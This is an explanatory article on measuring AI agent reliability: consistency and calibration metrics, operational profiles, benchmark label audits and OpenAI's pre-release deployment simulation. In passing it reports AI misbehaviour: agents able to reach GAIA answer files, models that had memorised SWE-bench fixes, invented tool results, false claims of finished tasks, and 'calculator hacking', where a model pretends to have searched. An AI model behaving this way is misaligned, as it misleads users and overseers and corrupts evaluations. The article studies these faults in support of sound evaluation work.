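Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the overall score because the damage comes from rare events, which an average hides. If the refund agent had the same three scores as the dashboard's leader, adding its safety score of 0.992 as a fourth component would raise its overall score from 0.87 to 0.90, despite the four serious violations. The researchers instead treat safety as a hard constraint, so gains elsewhere can't make up for any decline in safety. The separate safety score is still an average, so an airline would do better to limit the number of serious violations directly.

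### What the Princeton study found

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and dated from early 2024 to mid-2026, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash among the newest. The researchers tested them on GAIA's 165 tasks and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after dropping 24 others with known errors. In τ-bench, an agent talks with a simulated customer and changes bookings in a database. It passes if the database ends up in the right state.

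Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero where possible. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They also found three ways agents could access the GAIA answers, including through a file in the agent's own directory and copies of the benchmark online. They blocked all three before publishing the final results.

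The dashboard's figures below are averages over the two benchmarks.

| Metric | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest of 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Distributional trajectory consistency | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Sequential trajectory consistency | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Resource consistency | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Fault robustness | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Environment robustness | 0.82 | 1.00 |
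| Prompt robustness | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Brier score | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Compliance | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity | 0.39 | 0.88 |

Accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranged only from 0.69 to 0.87. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Reliability also varies with the kind of task. According to Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model has an overall reliability of 0.89 on τ-bench and 0.79 on GAIA. Most of the difference comes from consistency, which falls from 0.84 to 0.61.

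Agents that could solve a task often solved it in some runs but not others. The types of action they chose were more consistent than the order in which they took them, and their use of resources varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs.

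*APIFlow-Bench* (2026), which ran 19 models five times on each of 467 long software workflows, suggests the opposite. GPT-5.4 mini's score dropped by 26.3 points when it had to succeed on all five runs instead of one, while the leading models lost only 1.8 to 3.8 points. The two results may be compatible. Outcome consistency counts failing a task every time as consistent, which raises small models' scores. In APIFlow-Bench, even the weakest model solved 85% of the tasks at least once, so such failures were uncommon. A buyer who cares about steady success should probably give more weight to APIFlow-Bench.

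Most agents were almost perfectly robust to faults and changes of format. Rewording the task caused more trouble, particularly on GAIA, which gives agents more ways to go wrong than τ-bench does. On GAIA, a slightly different reading of the task can lead an agent to run a different web search.

The high scores for fault robustness deserve some suspicion because so few faults reached the agents. *Claw-Eval* (2026) used a harsher test, in which up to 60% of calls to simulated services failed or slowed down. As the failure rate rose, pass@3 barely changed but pass^3 fell sharply. Agents could usually succeed at least once in three attempts but rarely all three times. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with a pass^3 of 56.5% at the highest failure rate, but its gap between pass@3 and pass^3 still grew from 9.9 to 20.5 points.

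Calibration improved markedly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it was worse in some of the newest models. So agents have got better at estimating how often they succeed overall without getting much better at identifying their failures.

Agents in the study were severely overconfident on τ-bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the metrics to five OpenAI coding agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, on another benchmark and found that these agents were severely underconfident. Their confidence tracked the number of error messages they encountered, which was unrelated to whether they succeeded. A company therefore can't work out one correction for a model's overconfidence and use it for every job.

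Recent models broke far fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation on τ-bench. The researchers describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the worst harm score on the dashboard, 0.39, implies an average severity above medium. Harm scores are also unreliable for the best agents, which have few violations to average.

### Objections to the metrics

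The researchers argue that greater capability guarantees reliability only at the limit, where a model that is always right is also perfectly consistent and can be certain of every answer. They are replying to the objection that reliability problems will disappear as models become more capable. Of two agents with the same accuracy below 100%, one may fail on a known set of tasks and the other on different tasks each time. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that high-stakes unattended work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped being an issue. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach this.

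The dashboard supports the objection more than this reply suggests. The six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate, and the correlation between accuracy and overall reliability across all 15 agents is about 0.9. Some of this correlation is built into the metrics. An agent that always states 90% confidence has a Brier score (here, higher is better) of 0.35 if it solves 20% of its tasks and 0.83 if it solves 80%, although its confidence doesn't distinguish successes from failures in either case. Accuracy is a good guide to which of two very different agents is more reliable overall, but a much poorer guide to how a particular agent fails or which of several good agents is the most consistent.

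It is also hard to say how slow progress in reliability has been, because a point of accuracy and a point of reliability don't measure the same thing. The researchers acknowledge that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without improving slowly in absolute terms. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in about three years, but they don't expect progress to follow it because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

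Consistency is not always desirable. Someone who wants ideas for a story doesn't want the same ones every time, and an agent with several ways to solve a problem may get around an obstacle that would stop a more rigid one. The researchers agree and suggest that users drop or reweight any metric that conflicts with their purpose. That is reasonable, but it weakens the case for publishing one overall score.

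The equal weighting of the metrics is also subjective, although the team fixed its list of metrics before running the experiments and so could not pick those that showed slow progress. The dashboard's leading agent ranks first on predictability and second on consistency, but an agent that solves only about half of its tasks ranks first on robustness. The researchers advise users to look at the individual metrics that matter to them, which seems the right way to use the dashboard.

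The researchers concede that using an AI judge for safety is a weakness. The judge, GPT-4o, is also older than most of the models it judged and may miss violations that a person would see. This doesn't affect the accuracy figures, which come from answer keys and the state of the database. The team plans to add safety metrics that people have checked.

The researchers also concede that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do, and that they tried only one software set-up for each. The τ-bench score is based on 26 tasks, so each task accounts for nearly 4% of it. Setting the temperature to zero may have made some agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The tasks are also short. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that a person could finish the τ-bench tasks in minutes, while agents on longer jobs have more steps in which to accumulate errors.

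Engineers calculate reliability as a probability, which requires a definition of failure, a list of the situations the system will meet and how often, and a statement of the operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is well defined yet for agents, and they offer their metrics as a first step. An overall score of 0.87 is therefore not a probability, and a company can't use it to calculate how many failures to expect next month.

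### Results for newer models

OpenAI, Anthropic and others have released stronger models since the study. Nobody has yet tested them on all twelve metrics, but several benchmarks report results from repeated runs. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) includes two real models much like agents A and B. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each have a single-run success rate of 44% on its financial-audit tasks. Over eight runs, Astra, the newer model, solves more tasks at least once (76% against 64%) but fewer every time (13% against 18%), which makes it the less dependable of the two on this test.

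Astra looks much steadier in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tested agents 20 times on each of a set of business workflows. Astra ranked fifth for success on single runs, at 58.3%, but second for succeeding in all 20 runs, at 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the workflows at least once, more than any other model, but only 17.6% of them every time.

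In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar code, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in at least one of five runs on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. But Astra earned full marks in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with nine for Opus. A user who can check several attempts should prefer Opus, while one who needs a single attempt to be right may be better off with Astra. These differences between benchmarks suggest that a model's consistency depends on the type of task, so a company has to measure it on its own kind of work.

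A stable average can hide inconsistent results on individual tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 had the steadiest overall score in ExpertCrowd-SWE, within 0.4 points from run to run, but its results on individual tasks varied more than those of any other model. Its gains on some tasks offset its losses on others. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern for 50 tasks repeated with several models. Between 18% and 46% of the tasks gave varying results, depending on the model, while no model's average across all tasks rose by more than 0.03.

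On *Humanity's First Exam*, the test of easy questions, Claude Fable 5.2 is consistent but less robust. It answers 93.4% of the questions correctly on one try and 91.5% on all four of four tries. When it must also answer three close variants of each question correctly every time, its score falls to 73.7%. If its failures on the four versions were unrelated, the score would be 0.915 to the power of 4, or 70%. Fable's answers are stable for a given wording or layout, but success on one version doesn't guarantee success on another, and repeating the same question more often would not have revealed this.

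### Adding recovery from errors

The Princeton metrics mostly ignore what happens after an agent makes a mistake. *LEAF* (2026) measures this for AI models that control robots, by comparing success on the first attempt with success within three. Each model faced 120 task instances:

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Solved within three attempts | Share of first failures recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
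| GPT-6 Astra | 50.0% | 86.7% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.5% | 82.5% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.7% | 54.2% | 38% |

Sonnet fails more often and recovers less often than the other two models. The difference between Astra and Opus could be due to chance.

A second attempt can also succeed by luck, as it usually would for agent B. To check, the researchers gave fresh agents the same failed instances with the same feedback. Opus got the same result in 54 of 60 pairs of runs and Sonnet in 52 of 72. Luck therefore probably explains little of Opus's recovery and perhaps more of Sonnet's.

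*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses most of the Princeton metrics and adds recovery success and "time to safety", presumably the time an agent takes to return to a safe state after an error. It also counts how often an agent attempts a forbidden action and how often a safeguard blocks it. Testers set a minimum for each metric instead of calculating an overall score. They do this before the runs begin, which prevents them from adjusting the minimums to fit the results. Separate minimums are better for a bank than an average, because high consistency doesn't make up for an agent's inability to undo a wrong payment.

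Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, add recoverability and governability to the four Princeton families. They also count a correct answer as a failure if it rests on invalid reasoning, and treat an agent as successful if it notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the case to a person. That agent would fail on GAIA, which accepts only the right answer. An airline that wants its refund agent to ask for help when in doubt should use Pan and colleagues' definition of success, but it also needs to track how often the agent asks, because an agent that passed every request to staff would never fail by that definition.

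## Specifying and building test data that represent the field

An agent's score on any of these metrics depends on the tasks testers give it. If an airline wants the score to hold for its own customers, it first has to describe what those customers will ask for and how often. Without that description, nobody can tell whether the test cases resemble the field or were just easy to collect.

### The operational profile

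Software engineers call such a description an operational profile. It lists the situations a system will meet in the field and how often each occurs. The idea comes from John Musa's work on software reliability. According to *Software Safety Demonstration and Idemnification* (2015), Musa's profile consists of a program's "run types", the separate kinds of job it does, and the probability of each.

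Frequencies matter because a fault does harm only when someone triggers it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the faults each caused a failure, on average, about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

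An ordinary accuracy score is based on the assumption that the test set has the same mix of cases as the operational profile, according to *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). AI testers have rarely checked this. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) identified only two earlier studies that explicitly used an operational profile to test machine-learning components.

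### Boundaries and combinations of conditions

A profile also needs a boundary. Developers of automated vehicles set one by defining an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the vehicle to drive itself. For a driverless taxi, these might be mapped city streets, speeds below 80 km/h and no snow. The domain only lists what may happen. Zhao argues that testers also need the probabilities of different routes, weather and traffic inside it to estimate reliability.

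The airline could define a similar domain for its refund agent, covering requests in English or Portuguese for refunds of up to $2,000 on the airline's own tickets. Staff would handle everything else. The test set should then include some requests just outside the domain, such as a refund of $2,100 or a ticket from a partner airline, because the agent has to recognise them and pass them to staff.

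Inside the domain, some failures appear only when two or more conditions coincide. Combinatorial coverage is the share of such combinations that appear in at least one test case. Suppose the airline picks four conditions with three values each:

- language: English, Portuguese or a mixture
- message: complete, missing the booking number or contradictory
- fare: refundable, partly refundable or non-refundable
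- booking database: normal, slow or down.

Four conditions with three values each give 81 combinations (3⁴) but only 54 pairs of values, since there are six ways to choose two conditions and nine pairs of values for each. Each test case contains six pairs, so nine well-chosen cases can cover all 54. Starting from a normal case and changing one condition at a time also takes nine cases, but it covers only 30 pairs (56%) and never combines a Portuguese message with a slow database. Covering every combination of values for any three conditions takes 27 cases.

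Coverage is good for finding failures, but it doesn't show how often they will happen, because a pair that comes up every hour counts the same as one that comes up once a year.

### From success rates to expected field reliability

To estimate how often an agent will succeed in the field, testers multiply its success rate in each situation by the frequency of that situation and add up the results:

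expected field reliability = Σ (field frequency × success rate)

Suppose the airline has a profile of five situations and has measured the agent's success rate in each. The table shows the estimate for a normal week and for a week of storms.

| Situation | Success rate | Frequency, normal week | Contribution | Frequency, storm week | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete request for one flight | 98% | 60% | 58.8% | 35% | 34.3% |
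| Booking number missing | 90% | 20% | 18.0% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Trip already partly flown | 80% | 12% | 9.6% | 20% | 16.0% |
| Database fails during the task | 70% | 6% | 4.2% | 18% | 12.6% |
| Impostor asks for the refund | 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 2% | 1.0% |
| Expected field reliability | | | 91.6% | | 86.4% |

The agent is the same in both weeks, but the expected number of failures per 1,000 requests rises from 84 to 136. A plain average of the five success rates is 77.6%, which is right only if the situations are equally common.

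The airline may not know the frequencies exactly. If requests move from one situation to another, the estimate changes by the share that moves times the difference between the two success rates. Suppose the airline knows only that the database fails in 3% to 15% of requests, and that the share of complete requests rises or falls to compensate. Expected reliability in a normal week is then between 89.1% and 92.4%. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) builds this kind of sensitivity analysis into a testing process based on IEEE 1633, an industry standard. Testers find the situations where a change in frequency would matter most and assign extra tests to them.

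The accuracy of real models can depend just as much on the mix of inputs. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. A user could expect about 84% correct answers if 80% of their questions were of the easier kind, and about 62% if only 20% were.

The test cases for each situation also need the variety of wording that customers use. Zhao mentions an experiment in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by as much as 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning.

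### Oversampling rare situations

In a normal week, impostors account for only 10 of the 84 expected failures per 1,000 requests, but each of those failures pays a thief. If the airline drew 1,000 test cases in the same proportions as the field, only 20 would involve an impostor. The standard error of the agent's success rate on those 20 cases would be about 11 percentage points, so the airline could hardly tell an agent that stops half of all impostors from one that stops two-thirds.

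Testers therefore oversample rare but serious situations. With 200 cases of each situation, the standard error for impostors falls to about 3.5 points. The raw result, 776 successes in 1,000, no longer estimates field reliability, so the testers give each case a weight:

weight = share of the situation in the field ÷ its share in the test

A complete request gets a weight of 60/20, or 3, and an impostor case a weight of 2/20, or 0.1. The weighted success rate is again 91.6%. In this example, oversampling raises the standard error of the overall estimate only from 0.82 to 0.83 points, because more precise estimates for the harder situations nearly offset the less precise estimate for complete requests. Testing for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 requests would still take far more cases than this.

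Reweighting corrects the mix of situations but not the choice of cases within each one. If the testers fill the impostor group with the cleverest frauds they can invent, the 50% success rate will be too low, though such cases are still useful for finding faults. Zhao compares fault-finding tests to driving lessons, in which an instructor repeats the difficult manoeuvres, and reliability testing to the driving test, which should resemble ordinary driving. Many benchmarks are closer to the lessons because their designers choose hard tasks to expose weaknesses.

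### Who knows what the field is like

Before release, nobody knows the profile exactly. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) suggests that similar software and market research can give a rough estimate. An airline would have a better estimate, because its staff already handle refunds and know which requests are common, which ones go wrong and what customers leave out.

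Experts may be unable to give exact frequencies. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) lets them state vague beliefs or ranges instead. For example, an expert who is sure only that impostors make up between 1% and 4% of callers can give that range, and the final estimate then becomes a range too.

Users know which failures matter to them. Microsoft's PeopleLens is a pair of smart glasses that tells blind children who is around them. The PeopleLens developers report in *Assessing AI system performance* that missing a person did little harm, because the child could respond to the system's cues, look up and let the glasses try again. Announcing someone who had already left the room confused the children, so the team had to concentrate on false identifications. It also built tools that let parents and teachers look through the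 data and spot odd behaviour.

Logs of past use give the best frequencies for common situations, but they have gaps. Zhao notes that rare groups may have few records, that privacy rules limit what a company can keep, and that the feedback it records can be selective. An airline's chat log also omits the customers who gave up and phoned. Zhao proposes testing a profile by checking whether it helps predict what happens in later operation, which any company with a deployed system could do.

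### Where test data come from

Data that testers collect in the field are the most realistic. Microsoft's PeopleLens combined a face-recognition model that had previously exceeded 90% accuracy with an established model for locating people. On a realistic dataset, in which people didn't always face the camera, the complete system recognised only 10% of them. Microsoft attributes this to new problems that arise from combining models. The more difficult pictures probably contributed too, but the published figures don't separate the two causes. Field collection is usually expensive, so it covers few places and weeks. An airline that collected refund requests in May would get almost no requests about snowstorms.

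Logs are much cheaper and can supply thousands of real requests, which a developer can replay with a new model. But they rarely contain a verified right answer. A refund that an employee granted last year may have been a mistake, or may have followed a policy that has since changed. Logs also reflect the system that produced them, so if the old chatbot accepted only short messages, its log contains no long ones.

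Testers can also alter real cases, for example by translating a request into Portuguese, removing the booking number or adding typing errors. If the agent succeeds on the original and repeatedly fails on the altered version, they know that the alteration caused the failure. Rabanser and colleagues recommend building benchmarks that generate such variations automatically, partly because an agent can't look up the answers to a new variation online. However, an alteration can change the right answer without anyone noticing. For example, moving a flight date by a week may take the request past the refund deadline. Altered cases also keep any gaps in the original set, and testers usually have to guess how common each alteration is in the field.

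Synthetic cases come from a simulation, a statistical procedure or a language model. They can cover situations that are too rare, dangerous or private to collect, such as a fraud that no one has tried yet. Typically, the set as a whole is unrealistic even though each case is plausible. For example, a language model may write 500 messages from angry customers that all give the booking number in the first sentence.

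Synthetic tasks also contain plain errors. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a test of how agents deal with emotional customers, required every generated task to be feasible and consistent with company policy, and ran the reference solutions as a check. People then reviewed all 580 tasks and found that 101 (17%) needed correction. A person using the agent's tools also completed a selection of tasks that every model had failed on every trial, showing that those tasks were possible.

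### Checking the data

Department of Defense policy requires three steps for data that developers use to build or assess an AI model. Verification confirms that the data are technically sound, with correct labels, a usable format, enough cases and no sign of tampering. Validation confirms that the data suit the mission, with realistic proportions of the conditions of use and labels for everything that matters. Accreditation is official approval of the data for a specific use.

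A set of 5,000 correctly labelled refund requests, all for domestic flights, would pass verification but fail validation at an airline where half the requests concern international trips. An airline that flies only domestic routes could accredit the set for testing refunds, but it would need a new accreditation decision before using it to test an agent that handles lost luggage.

The policy was already familiar for simulations, but applying it to machine-learning data is new. When the Department published its guidebook in February 2025, it had issued no official guidance on how to comply. The guidebook recommends a data card for each dataset that records where the data came from, when and why they were collected, every later transformation, and any known limitations. A tester who reads on the card that a tool filled in many missing values knows to check whether the data still resemble field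 conditions.

The guidebook suggests comparing synthetic data with real data by principal components analysis, which finds the combinations of features along which cases differ most. Testers analyze each set separately and compare the results. Suppose that in real refund requests, longer messages tend to involve larger sums, with a correlation of 0.6. After the testers put both features on the same scale, the first component accounts for (1 + 0.6)/2, or 80%, of the variation. If length and sum are uncorrelated in the synthetic requests, it accounts for only 50%. Comparing averages could miss this difference, because the average length and sum could be identical in the two sets.

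A large mismatch suggests a flaw in how the developers generated the data, but a match is much weaker evidence that the data are sound, because the method detects only linear relationships among the measured features. The guidebook also advises developers to watch for differences in a model's performance on real and synthetic inputs. This check is probably more useful for testers. If an agent solves 95% of the synthetic requests in one situation and 80% of the real ones, the synthetic requests are too easy.

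### Wrong answer keys in τ-bench

Even a widely used benchmark can have incorrect labels. In an audit at Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025, *SABER*) checked the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In one task, the answer key included sending a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The airline's written policy allowed a certificate only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking, which this customer didn't want to do. An agent that followed the policy therefore failed the task. In a retail task, the answer key included exchanging a product for an identical one, which the shop's policy prohibited.

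*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate audit that the team carried out before they learned of Amazon's. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks on which the more capable agents did worse. Two AI models then read the records and judged whether the answers should have passed, and people checked each task. The team found faults in 25 tasks: nine had keys that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

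Without the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the agents averaged less than 2% on the faulty half. Bad labels distort some metrics much more than others. Rabanser and colleagues found that dropping Amazon's 24 tasks raised accuracy and usually improved predictability, but had no reliable effect on consistency or robustness.

The two audits agree on only 20 faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues considered five more faulty, but these are among the 26 "clean" tasks that Princeton used for its reliability dashboard, so nearly a fifth of that set is in dispute. When AI models audited the tasks, GPT-5 flagged 23 of the 25 that people had identified as faulty, plus 12 others, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 24 of them, plus 9 others. Models are therefore useful for a first pass, with people making the final decision.

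The search by Kirgis and colleagues also started from failures, so it was likely to find only faults that made scores too low. If an answer key accepts a wrong answer, no failed run reveals the error. A thorough audit therefore needs to include a sample of passing runs.

Similar errors occur in the benchmark's successor, τ²-bench. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who asked to cancel two reservations and wanted the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made the right changes and correctly reported $708, but it was marked as failing because the answer key required 1628, which included the reservations the customer had asked to cancel.

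### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real problem that programmers reported and fixed in an open-source Python project. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and its own fix must pass hidden tests. OpenAI created this version in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench. It became a standard measure of coding ability.

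In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

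They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required a particular way of writing the solution. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the problem report never mentioned, so a correct solution with another name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, all of which had given o3 trouble. That is 82 tasks, or about 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no model could solve those tasks fairly, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, not far above the leading score at the time.

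Some models did solve such tasks, which suggested contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had memorized roughly which version of the software introduced the parameter.

OpenAI then checked for leakage more systematically. It gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each task, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns to find out what each had memorized. One AI judge rated how much each reply revealed, and in the strongest cases another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. Each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's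 ID number.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training. It doesn't show how many points each model gained from that exposure, and a model that reproduces a memorized solution to one task may still have solved most of the others by reasoning. When people use a benchmark to compare models a few points apart, this uncertainty makes the ranking doubtful.

Developers can also look for leakage by searching their training data for text from the test, and outsiders can compare a model's success on tasks published before and after its training cutoff. Benchmark designers can add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find and remove the test from their training data, but this works only if developers filter for it.

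OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as the replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws its recommendation. An AI-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and a panel of engineers identified 249.

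If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. One possible reason is that some tests are too lenient. The engineers named tests that let incomplete fixes pass as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the AI-assisted review found this in only 4.1%.

Both benchmarks reuse records of real work, and OpenAI attributes many of their flaws to this. Programmers wrote the reports for colleagues who could ask questions, and they wrote the tests to check one specific fix. OpenAI now favours tasks that experienced developers write specifically for evaluation. These tasks should allow fairer grading, but they no longer show which problems programmers meet in their work, or how often. A company that commissions such tasks still needs a profile from its own records to weight the results.

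### How test sets age and how people renew them

Even without leakage, a test set can become less useful because models improve until nearly all of them pass, or because the field changes. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that over half of the tasks in Online Mind2Web, a benchmark that uses live websites, changed in some way within a year. Similarly, when an airline changes its refund policy, part of its test set becomes wrong, even if the airline has kept the set private.

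Many benchmark teams now publish corrections. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of agents that work through a computer's command line, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks and introduced continuous validation. The score of Claude Code with Opus 4.6 improved by 12.1% as a result, the largest improvement reported. Sierra, which created τ-bench, has added many fixes from users to the benchmark's airline, retail and telecom tasks. Scores from before and after such a revision aren't comparable, so a report should always state the version of the test.

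Zhao recommends dating the operational profile as well, and deciding in advance which changes will trigger an update. The airline could draw new requests from its logs every month, remove cases that no longer match its policy, and recalculate the weights. When it replaces part of the test set, it should run the same version of the agent on the old and new sets. If the success rate is 92% on the old set and 88% on the new one, the airline will know that the difference comes from the test data or chance, not from a decline in the agent.

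## Replaying real conversations to forecast behaviour before release

OpenAI tests a new model before release by having it answer messages from users' conversations with the previous model, then counting the faults in its replies. The company calls this method deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

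OpenAI's usual safety tests can't provide such a forecast because many of them consist of difficult prompts, which are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. A model that fails on 5% of these prompts might fail on one ordinary message in a thousand or one in a million.

### The five steps

1. OpenAI picks users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to the chosen message and removes everything after it.
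2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of fault that nobody is tracking yet.
4. The researchers add any important new fault to their list and freeze the instructions that an AI grader will use for each fault. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader with the same instructions assesses real replies from the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

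Suppose an airline replays 50,000 messages to its refund agent, and the grader finds 20 replies that promise a refund the policy doesn't allow. The forecast is then 40 such replies per 100,000. If the grader finds 60 per 100,000 after release, the forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Williams and colleagues usually measure error this way, dividing the larger rate by the smaller, because a difference in percentage points would look tiny for any rare fault.

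The new model writes only one reply per conversation, because the user's next message was a response to the old model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The method could still miss a fault that builds up over a long conversation, since all the earlier replies come from the old model.

The audit in the third step matters because a fixed list includes only the faults people thought of in advance. The study's 20 categories don't include sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025, although one covers replies that reinforce delusional beliefs.

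### The test on four ChatGPT models

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions, which reason in writing before they answer. Eleven of the 20 categories concern content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concern misaligned behaviour, which goes against what the developer or user intends, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking was the grader.

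The researchers preregistered the GPT-5.4 study, recording their forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rules before looking at the results. They filed the first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. The main forecasts were therefore blind to the results but made after release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

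The researchers compared the method with two simpler ones. One estimates the new rate from the model's score on difficult prompts, which is possible only for nine categories of prohibited content. The other assumes that every rate will match the previous model's. The table shows six of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate | Error of forecast | Error if assumed unchanged |
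|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0× | 1.6× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7× | 1.1× |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

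The replays were good at predicting whether a fault would become more or less common. Among the prohibited-content categories, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across the three model changes. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), while the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 20 categories, the replays correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

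The gap between 92% and 54% is partly due to the researchers counting ties as misses. Three of the six misses for difficult prompts concern extremist content, where the models failed on none of the prompts before or after the change, so the prompts predicted no direction. Without those three cases, the replays were right in nine of ten and the difficult prompts in seven of ten. When the researchers included small changes too, the figures were 20 of 27 and 16 of 27. Small changes matter less, but a developer can't know before release which changes will be large.

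The forecast rates also correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. These figures are less impressive than they sound, because common faults tend to stay common and rare ones rare. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the forecasts have a logarithmic correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates. GPT-5.2's old rates, which require no simulation, have a correlation of about 0.87, and the median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

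GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The researchers found that their audit would have caught this before release. It was the only significant new fault they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, and it was fairly common, so catching it is little evidence of how well the audit would find rarer faults. For GPT-5.4, they had predicted no new kind of misaligned behaviour above about three cases per 100,000, and an audit of real conversations found none. This result depends on their assumption that the audit catches any fault that occurs at least ten times in the sample.

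### Where the forecasts failed

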